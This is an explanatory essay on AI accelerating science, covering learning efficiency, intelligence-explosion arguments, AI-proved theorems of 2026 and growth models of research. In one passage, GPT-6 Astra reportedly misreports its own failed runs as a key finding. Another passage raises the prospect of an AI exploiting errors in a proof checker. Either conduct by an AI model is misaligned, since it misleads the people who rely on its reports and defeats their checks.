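# If machines learn faster than people: the long-run future of science, civilisation and the universe

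## What it means for machines to learn faster than people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought. Most current AI systems learn through a training program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs fit a very large set of examples. The best known are language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further on tasks that a person or a computer can score. Until recently, only people did science, built industries and wrote down the results for their successors. If machines do these things faster, the pace of discovery no longer depends on how quickly people study and work. Economists, physicists and philosophers have tried to work out what would follow, over periods from the next ten years to the time after the last stars burn out.

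Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is an AI system, or a collective of them, that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the laboratory Google DeepMind, illustrates this standard with an imagined group of tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

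Technological maturity is the state of a civilisation that has developed nearly every worthwhile technology that physics allows. Nobody can list them all. Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits of physics and logic are not even enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

### Less time, less data, and pooled experience

"Learning faster" has at least three meanings, and machines are ahead of people in some of them and far behind in others.

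Measured in calendar time, machines already learn much faster than people. *HRM-Text* is a small language model that its developers trained from scratch in 1.9 days on 16 graphics chips, for about $1,500. According to *HRM-Text* (2026), it answered 60.7% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, and 84.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. A person needs years of schooling to reach those scores.

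Machines learn faster than people but use much more energy to do so. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) notes that training a large language model takes gigawatt-hours, while a human brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day. Twenty years of brain activity therefore takes at most about 7 megawatt-hours, and a training run of, say, 10 gigawatt-hours uses over a thousand times as much. This comparison overstates the machine's disadvantage a little, because a model is trained once and every copy can use the result, whereas each child starts from the beginning.

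People learn language from far less data than machines do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) follows a small open model, Pythia-160m, through its training. After roughly 230 billion words, the model could pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair 74% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. A child has heard something like 100 million words by age 13, about 2,300 times fewer, and speaks the language fluently. The paper rightly treats this comparison as only an order-of-magnitude illustration. Children also see and touch what the words are about, and other people answer them. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), which puts a college-aged person's total at about 350 million words, gives the same warning. Some of the gap may come from counting only the words.

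Most improvements are small compared with the gap between machines and people. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a change in architecture that lets a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) reach the same test score with about 30% less text. Even savings of that size deserve some suspicion, because the same paper notes that developers of new training algorithms had claimed savings of 29–50%, which shrank to at most 9% in one large test against well-tuned rivals. The model in *HRM-Text* used 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 100 to 900 times fewer than models of similar ability. That is still around 90 times what the college student has encountered, and the training set held only instructions paired with responses, which are much more concentrated than ordinary text. Machines therefore remain worse than people at learning from each word, though nobody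 has shown that they must stay so.

The remaining meaning, that copies of a model can pool what they learn, has no close human counterpart. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model each work for a day on different things and then merge what they learned. The merged model gains 10,000 days of experience, or about 27 years, every day. Because the copies work 24 hours a day, this equals 120 human working years of 2,000 hours each.

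Developers already pool learning in a similar way during training. Many chips work through different examples at once, each computes how the model's internal numbers should change, and the system averages the changes. This mostly stops after training, because developers usually release a model with its internal numbers fixed. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, among the clear weaknesses of present systems. Developers can still pool experience more slowly by collecting records of a model's work and training a successor on them.

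The figure of 27 years is also too high. Copies that do similar work learn similar things. A record of what another copy did can lack the causal information a learner needs to make its own decisions. And some things can be learned only by following them over time. Ten thousand doctors who each watch a patient for one day do not learn how a disease progresses over 27 years.

### The advantages of digital minds

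Exact copying is one of six advantages that Genewein and colleagues say digital intelligence has over biological intelligence. Most of them exist because engineers have the complete code and memory of an AI system and can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer.

Some of the advantages machines have over people in learning are speed and size, which a brain can't gain from a larger supply of energy. Language models can read several books in seconds. More chips can make a system's internal processing faster, or let it follow many lines of reasoning at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.

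The other advantages concern what can happen to a mind once it exists. An operator can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, so after paying to train one expert, the operator can have as many as there are computers to run them. The operator can also pause a copy, store it and restart it years later. Copies can share their raw experience directly, whereas a human teacher has to condense it into words. A system can also move to a faster or more economical computer. All six advantages grow with computing power, so on this account the gap between people and machines widens even if nobody finds a better learning method.

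People may also have some advantages over machines. Some of the brain's energy efficiency may come from analogue processing, which could in principle need less energy than digital computation. Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues discuss, sees an advantage in how little information people can exchange through speech, because this forces them to form compact ideas about the world and one another. A machine that can exchange far more information might never need to form such ideas. Training on human writing does seem to give models many human abstractions, but whether it gives them enough is an open question.

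The time that physical experiments take is a harder limit to overcome. Where simulation is too crude to replace them, experiments on animals, economies or the weather can go no faster than the processes they study. A system that reads all of immunology in an afternoon still has to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

So far the learner has stayed the same while it learns. The statistician I. J. Good asked what happens when machines also take over the design of machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones. His argument, with its unstated premise written in, goes like this:

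1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. (This is the assumption. It does not follow from steps 1 to 3.)
5. So improvement continues from one generation to the next, and machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
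6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Steps 1 to 3 imply one round of improvement. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design a machine better than any people can design, then it can design one better than itself. But these steps alone don't show that improvement would continue for ten rounds or a hundred.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing premise a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says it could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. In that last case, every generation would improve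 on the one before, but the compounded gains would level off at about 21% above the starting point.

Chalmers replies that the thesis need only hold for one type of system over a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, provided those steps add up to superintelligence. This makes the argument much harder to refute, but it also turns it into a claim about how research actually goes, which needs evidence. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the evidence counts against the thesis and that the growth assumptions behind an explosion are scientifically implausible. The dispute now centres on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software without new chips, because researchers can at least try to measure the returns there.

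Good's forecasting record is a reason for some caution, because he thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). As a Gizmodo article recalls, he also attached a condition to step 6 that many quotations leave out, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

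### Three shapes of growth

Whether step 4 holds decides what kind of curve progress follows. In exponential growth, a quantity's doubling time stays constant. Computing power for AI has grown roughly this way. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. Growth at that rate would reach a factor of ten billion in a decade.

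In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Chalmers recounts an example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. That is physically impossible, so any real growth of this kind has to slow down at some point.

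S-shaped growth starts fast and flattens near a ceiling. In the table, all three curves start at a size of 1, and the S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Shape | Doubling time | Size after *t* years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stays at 2 years | $2^{t/2}$ | 2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1,024 |
| Faster than exponential | halves with each doubling | $4/(4-t)$ | 2 | 4 | 40 | none (infinite at year 4) |
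| S-shaped | lengthens until doubling stops | $10/(1+9 \cdot 2^{-t/2})$ | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 9.9 |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable at year 2, so a short run of early data reveals very little about where the ceiling is or whether growth will speed up before reaching it.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The best AI systems now prove major theorems, carry engineering projects through several days of work, and complete about two in five paid freelance projects to a professional's standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the last of these abilities with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, collected mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether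 a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's product page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

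Some of the rise on the index probably reflects budgets and set-up as well as better models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July 2026, it had up to $150 to spend per project, against $50 for its rivals, and that all the new entrants worked with a second AI system that inspected each draft as a demanding client would. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is very large.

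Models have done less well on other tests. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the standards on average, but that the group would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard.

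According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", and "jagged" seems about right. The Remote Labor Index cannot settle whether it is AGI, because the index compares AI systems with specialists, and a typical person would fail most of its projects too. But a typical person can keep learning on the job and notice when something has gone wrong, abilities that present systems largely lack.

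If that gap closes, it raises four questions. How fast could discovery and industry advance? Returns to research, which people can measure now, give part of the answer. How far could knowledge reach before logic, physics or a shortage of things left to find stopped it? Who, or what, would steer a civilisation in which machines do most of the thinking? And how would that civilisation end, given that the universe is expanding and its usable energy is finite?

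## Mathematics in 2026: a science where machines make major discoveries

Mathematics is the first science in which machines have overtaken people at a central part of the work, proving or refuting statements that somebody has already written down precisely. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, and from early November they settled a famous one about once a week. People posed nearly all of these problems but often cannot yet follow the solutions.

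### From Erdős problems to the invariant subspace problem

The year's early results were more modest. In May Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who follows this work on his blog, reported that a Google DeepMind system had settled nine problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By August an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more substantial problems, which Aaronson describes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years as a graduate student on one of them, a problem about quantum games. He responded with "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026). OpenAI then proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was only the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster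 math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The larger results followed within two months:

- On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Another result, L = BPL, means that random numbers add no power to a computer with very little memory.
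- In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), reported that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run.
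- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to *n* can stray from a simple formula, roughly to the square root of *n*. Up to one million, for example, the formula gives about 78,627 primes and the true number is 78,498. The difference is about 130, and the square root is 1,000.
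- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that one standard quantity computed from a table of numbers, the permanent, needs far more additions and multiplications than its close cousin, the determinant.
- On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.
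- On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional (Hilbert) space maps some smaller subspace into itself. Claude constructed one that does not, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

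People contributed very different amounts to these proofs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search for the Riemann proof, which began in an easier area of mathematics, and says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. This proof is therefore a joint discovery, and weaker evidence than the others that machines can do such work alone.

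### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and programs for graphics, engineering and AI multiply matrices constantly. When both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the product has *n*² entries, and the school method needs *n* multiplications for each, or *n*³ in all. With cleverer methods, the number of operations grows as a smaller power of *n*, and the lowest exponent that methods can approach is written ω. Any method has to write down *n*² entries, so ω is at least 2.

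Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 3 by cutting each matrix into four blocks and multiplying them with seven block products instead of eight. When his method is applied again inside each block, the work grows sevenfold whenever *n* doubles, or as *n* to the power log₂ 7, about 2.81. Decades of refinements lowered this exponent to 2.371177, and many researchers expected it to end at 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be".

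According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026), OpenAI abandoned the earlier methods and started from polynomials. It lowered the exponent to 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) rebuilds the October proof as an explicit algorithm. The main step multiplies one polynomial $A$ by many others, $P_1, \dots, P_{c+1}$, using fewer multiplications than there are products.

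1. Form $c$ mixtures, $E_j = P_j - zP_{j+1}$, and multiply each by $A$.
2. Shift the results and add them. Everything in between cancels:
$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1}AE_j = AP_1 - z^cAP_{c+1}.$$
3. If $c$ is large, the two remaining terms do not overlap, so $AP_1$ is visible in the sum and the other products follow one by one. This makes $c+1$ products from $c$ multiplications. But each mixture is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which uses up the saving.
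4. The sum has a gap between its two terms. Add a very small multiple of another polynomial, $Q$, to the mixtures, so that the middle part of $AQ$ lands in the gap. Now $c$ multiplications give $c+2$ useful outputs, and the mixtures are no longer than before.

Repeated in many variables and translated into matrices, this trick gives every exponent above

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

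For $c = 10$ the formula gives 2.367, already just below the old record, and for $c = 100$ it gives 2.261. As $c$ grows, the two logarithms approach $3/c$ and $2/c$, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the whole expression tends to 9/4.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that no combination of these particular ingredients can lower the exponent further, but it left other methods open. OpenAI's November proof ruled those out too. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which works by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress a network of simple operations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

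The number 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof assigns a number to the information that different parts of a calculation share, and this number behaves like a distance. Matrix multiplication corresponds to three points that share information in pairs, and the critical arrangement places them at the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. Each pair of tips is 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. One bit shared by all three points is assigned 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4. Zhou has since extended the result from three points to *k* points that all share information in pairs, where the exponent is *k*²/4.

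### What the new exponent saves

For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the exponents give these counts if each method needs exactly *n* to the power of its exponent:

| Method or bound | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Best method before September 2026 | 2.371 | 3.1 billion |
| The exact value | 2.25 | 1 billion |
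| What many researchers had hoped for | 2 | 0.1 billion |

By this count, the new method takes a thousandth as much work as the method taught in school and a third as much as the previous best method.

Nobody will see that saving on a real computer, because the exponent omits a constant factor. Suppose the new method takes *C* times *n*^2.25 operations. It then beats the school method only when *n* is larger than *C*^(4/3). If *C* were one million, *n* would have to exceed 100 million, and storing one such matrix at eight bytes per number would take 80 petabytes. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", with enormous constants. OpenAI's original October argument did not construct an algorithm. Even an exact count of operations leaves out the time a computer spends moving numbers in and out of memory, which often decides practical speed.

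The lower bound is just as loose for small matrices. It is *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which rounds up to 3 for two-by-two matrices, while the true minimum is 7. So engineers can still look for better methods at the sizes they use.

### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the 2026 proofs would be hard to trust without Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. An author, human or machine, writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

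For the 9/4 theorem that part is easy, because the file with the statement is short. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one step, and defines the exponent from that count. The written theorem also allows division. Maier notes that this difference hardly matters, since Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite number systems division can be removed without raising the exponent. On 5 December an outside group rebuilt the formal proof of the list-testing bound from its 592 files and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages, both of which accepted it, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

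The Riemann proof depends on Lean even more, because it is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the proof a day after the announcement. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that errors in Lean's core have let it accept a proof that 0 = 1, and that an AI system with a strong enough motive could exploit such errors. He sees no sign that this is happening. By late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, but several results without one had failed, including three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October over a sign error.

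### Solving without understanding

Mathematicians can know from a checked proof that a theorem is true and still have no idea why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, could not read OpenAI's proof without help from AI. The proof relies on a new code that she called "alien craziness".

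Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to this kind of progress before most of these results appeared. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well while people solved the problems, because it was hard to finish a difficult proof without learning why the theorem holds, but a company can now use AI to get the solution without that understanding.

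The Riemann proof fits this argument almost perfectly, but the matrix result does not. OpenAI's October proof was 13 pages long, and within four weeks outside researchers had simplified it, extended it to every number system and turned it into an explicit algorithm. By the end of November Zhou was building a wider theory on the November proof. Mathematicians have also worked through AI's proof, from earlier in the autumn, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). So people can come to understand a machine's solution after it appears, sometimes quickly. The length and style of the proof seem to matter a great deal, and companies could choose to improve both. It is harder to say whether people could keep up with machine science indefinitely.

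The Association for Human Mathematics went further than the medallists and condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thinks this position is untenable. He argues that open problems belong to anyone who wants to try them, and that mathematicians' wish to solve them personally is a career interest that gives the public no reason to wait. He adds that nobody could enforce a ban once anyone with a subscription can use such systems. But his view on understanding is close to the medallists'. He knows of no direct practical use for the October results, and expects uses to come once people understand the ideas, unless they leave the understanding to AI as well.

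### Who gets the credit

AI has made credit harder to assign in mathematics, where people have traditionally earned jobs and reputations by proving things first. The sharpest dispute is over the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had made significant progress on it, and alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. OpenAI denies all the allegations.

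There is also no agreed way to assign authorship of the work. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI lists itself as the author of papers, while Anthropic lists Claude. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI by late November.

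These disclosures describe very different divisions of labour. *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor* (2026) credits its author with the problem and the original idea, and GPT-6 Astra with help on the proofs. In a paper on finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem open for decades, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues write that AI generated the main ideas entirely. The three checked the argument and made it clearer. If machines keep supplying the ideas, human mathematicians may spend much of their time checking and explaining, which the profession has so far rewarded less than discovery.

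### What remains open

The best-known problem still open is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts think the answer is no. Aaronson's confidence in that answer fell from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption about how hard such problems are, and rose to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. A November 2026 Yam News report also lists the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as open, though OpenAI has published partial results on the first two.

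Elliptic curves show a different kind of limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how rich a supply of solutions in fractions it has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, 2026). Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding more record curves cannot prove that they have none, which would take an idea that neither people nor machines have yet had.

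### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics suits machines because it needs no experiments and a program can check the results. A system can try thousands of approaches and use the proof checker Lean to reject the ones that fail, so mistakes waste little more than computing time. For one group of results in August, OpenAI estimated that the search would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*. Automatic checking probably helps in training too, because it gives a model a reliable score on an unlimited supply of problems.

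Few other sciences have both advantages. Theoretical physics and much of computer science come close, and similar progress will very likely reach them soon. In biology or medicine, AI can already propose hypotheses and analyse data, but no program can certify that a drug is safe, so research still has to wait for trials. If experiments take up half of a project's time, even instant thinking would only double its speed. The mathematical results are strong evidence that machines can do the thinking, but almost no evidence of how quickly laboratories, trials and factories could use it.

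## A century of progress in ten years: the MacAskill and Moorhouse model

The mathematical results of 2026 needed almost nothing but thinking. How much AI would speed up the rest of science and technology depends on how much thinking it can add and how much progress each addition brings. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate both in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and conclude that advanced AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

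To illustrate that speed, they replay the last century ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Only about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

Their argument is about research effort, the total thinking that people and machines devote to discovery, measured in equivalent human researchers. The world has roughly ten million human researchers, and their combined effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on the total while AI's share is very small, but a large effect once AI reaches parity, the point where it contributes as much as all human researchers together. The table sets both efforts at 1 in the year of parity.

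| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 before parity | 0.92 | 0.0016 | 0.93 | |
| 1 before parity | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.08 times |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 1 after parity | 1.04 | 25 | 26 | 13 times |
| 2 after parity | 1.08 | 625 | 626 | 24 times |

Within about two years, the total's growth rises from close to the human rate to close to the machine rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could well come within one.

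MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because AI effort rises 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while human effort rises 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. The argument works just as well with this smaller number.

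### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

The number of AI researchers that the world can run depends on how much computing power is available and how much each one needs. Computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls roughly tenfold. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost around $0.04, or 500 times less. Together, growing computing power and falling costs increase the number of AI researchers of fixed ability that the world can run about 25-fold a year.

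Trends in training give the tenfold figure some support. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these raise effective training compute by a bit more than tenfold a year. As a rough rule, each doubling of effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability.

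The inputs are rough. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval on the growth of training compute ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives 40-fold a year as a reasonable estimate of the fall in cost, which would raise the figure of 25 to 100. A 2026 report on superintelligence by Google DeepMind researchers also gives about tenfold a year for the growth of effective computing power.

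The step from more copies to more research is less certain. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that others may disagree. They think this is probably an underestimate, because developers could use the same gains to run smarter models, and in some fields an exceptional human researcher is hundreds of times more productive than a colleague. But the calculation only applies once an AI system can do a researcher's whole job. If every copy tends to overlook its own mistakes, running a million copies doesn't solve that problem. When Epoch AI gave leading models its staff's work in 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The 25-fold figure therefore describes what would happen after AI matches human researchers, and is a poor guide to when that will happen.

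### The idea production function

Twice as much research does not bring twice as much progress. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a fixed amount of labour and equipment. The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*, *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

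The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, because researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or follow the same dead end. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only about 30 times faster.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as people use up the easy ones. The paper sets it at 2.4, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated for the period 1930 to 2015. With these two values, effort must rise about ninefold ($2^{2.4/0.75}$) each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

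If effort grows at a steady rate $g_S$, technology settles at the growth rate where the two sides balance:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda g_S}{\beta} = \frac{0.75 \times 4\%}{2.4} = 1.25\% \text{ a year}$$

A hundred years at 1.25% multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. That is what a century of progress means in this model.

### Why a century in a decade takes about 600 times the effort

Achieving the same rise in ten years requires growth ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. The paper's notes give a two-step calculation of the effort required.

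1. Progress has to speed up tenfold. Because of duplication, effort must rise by more than that, by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5.
2. Ideas now get harder to find ten times as quickly. To keep up, effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is a factor of $1.4^{10}$, or about 29.

Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620. The paper rounds this to "600 or more", or about one doubling a year.

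This is on the low side, because research effort can't increase 21-fold on the first day. If it grows smoothly, it has to rise about 2,600-fold over the decade, or 2.2-fold a year, to make up for the slow start. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far faster growth than that from AI.

In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only when power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year. Solving the equation for smooth growth at these rates gives the following progress.

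| Yearly growth in research effort | Rise over ten years | Years of progress at the present rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 times | 10 |
| 2-fold | 1,000 times | about 80 |
| 2.2-fold | 2,600 times | about 100 |
| 5-fold | 10 million times | about 280 |
| 25-fold | 100 trillion times | about 660 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse solved the equation numerically and got more than 300 years of progress for the fivefold case. Either way, the result is well above a century. Even if duplication is much worse than they assume, with λ at 0.5 and β lowered in proportion, fivefold growth brings more than 200 years of progress in ten.

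Duplication could also be less severe for machines. Some of the apparent duplication among human researchers may arise because the profession takes on less able people as it grows, whereas each new copy of an AI system would be as able as the last. But copies of one model approach problems in similar ways, so they may repeat each other's work more than people do.

The fivefold scenario is less conservative than its "conservative" label suggests. It assumes that algorithms will keep improving almost as fast as they do now for another ten years, even though training runs have stopped growing. It also requires a thousand times as much computing power for running models. If new chips keep giving 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, computing per dollar will rise 20-fold in ten years, and the other factor of 50 has to come from spending more. The scenario therefore already includes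 a good deal of industrial growth, because it requires building those chips and the power stations to run them.

### The software feedback loop

None of the conservative figures depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software without new chips. Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to software research.

Suppose the performance of AI software is proportional to $C^r$, where *C* is the total research done on it so far. The number *r* is how many times performance doubles when total research doubles once. With a fixed stock of chips, software that performs twice as well does research twice as fast. Let the first doubling of performance take a year.

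- If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes eight and a half months and the one after that six. Progress accelerates.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year.
- If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third four. Progress continues but soon becomes too slow to matter.

The threshold is therefore 1, meaning that each doubling of research must at least double performance, and must keep doing so over many doublings. Most inventions fall far short. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including researchers at Xerox, so it must have slightly sped up the design of the next photocopier, but it did not set off an explosion of photocopier technology.

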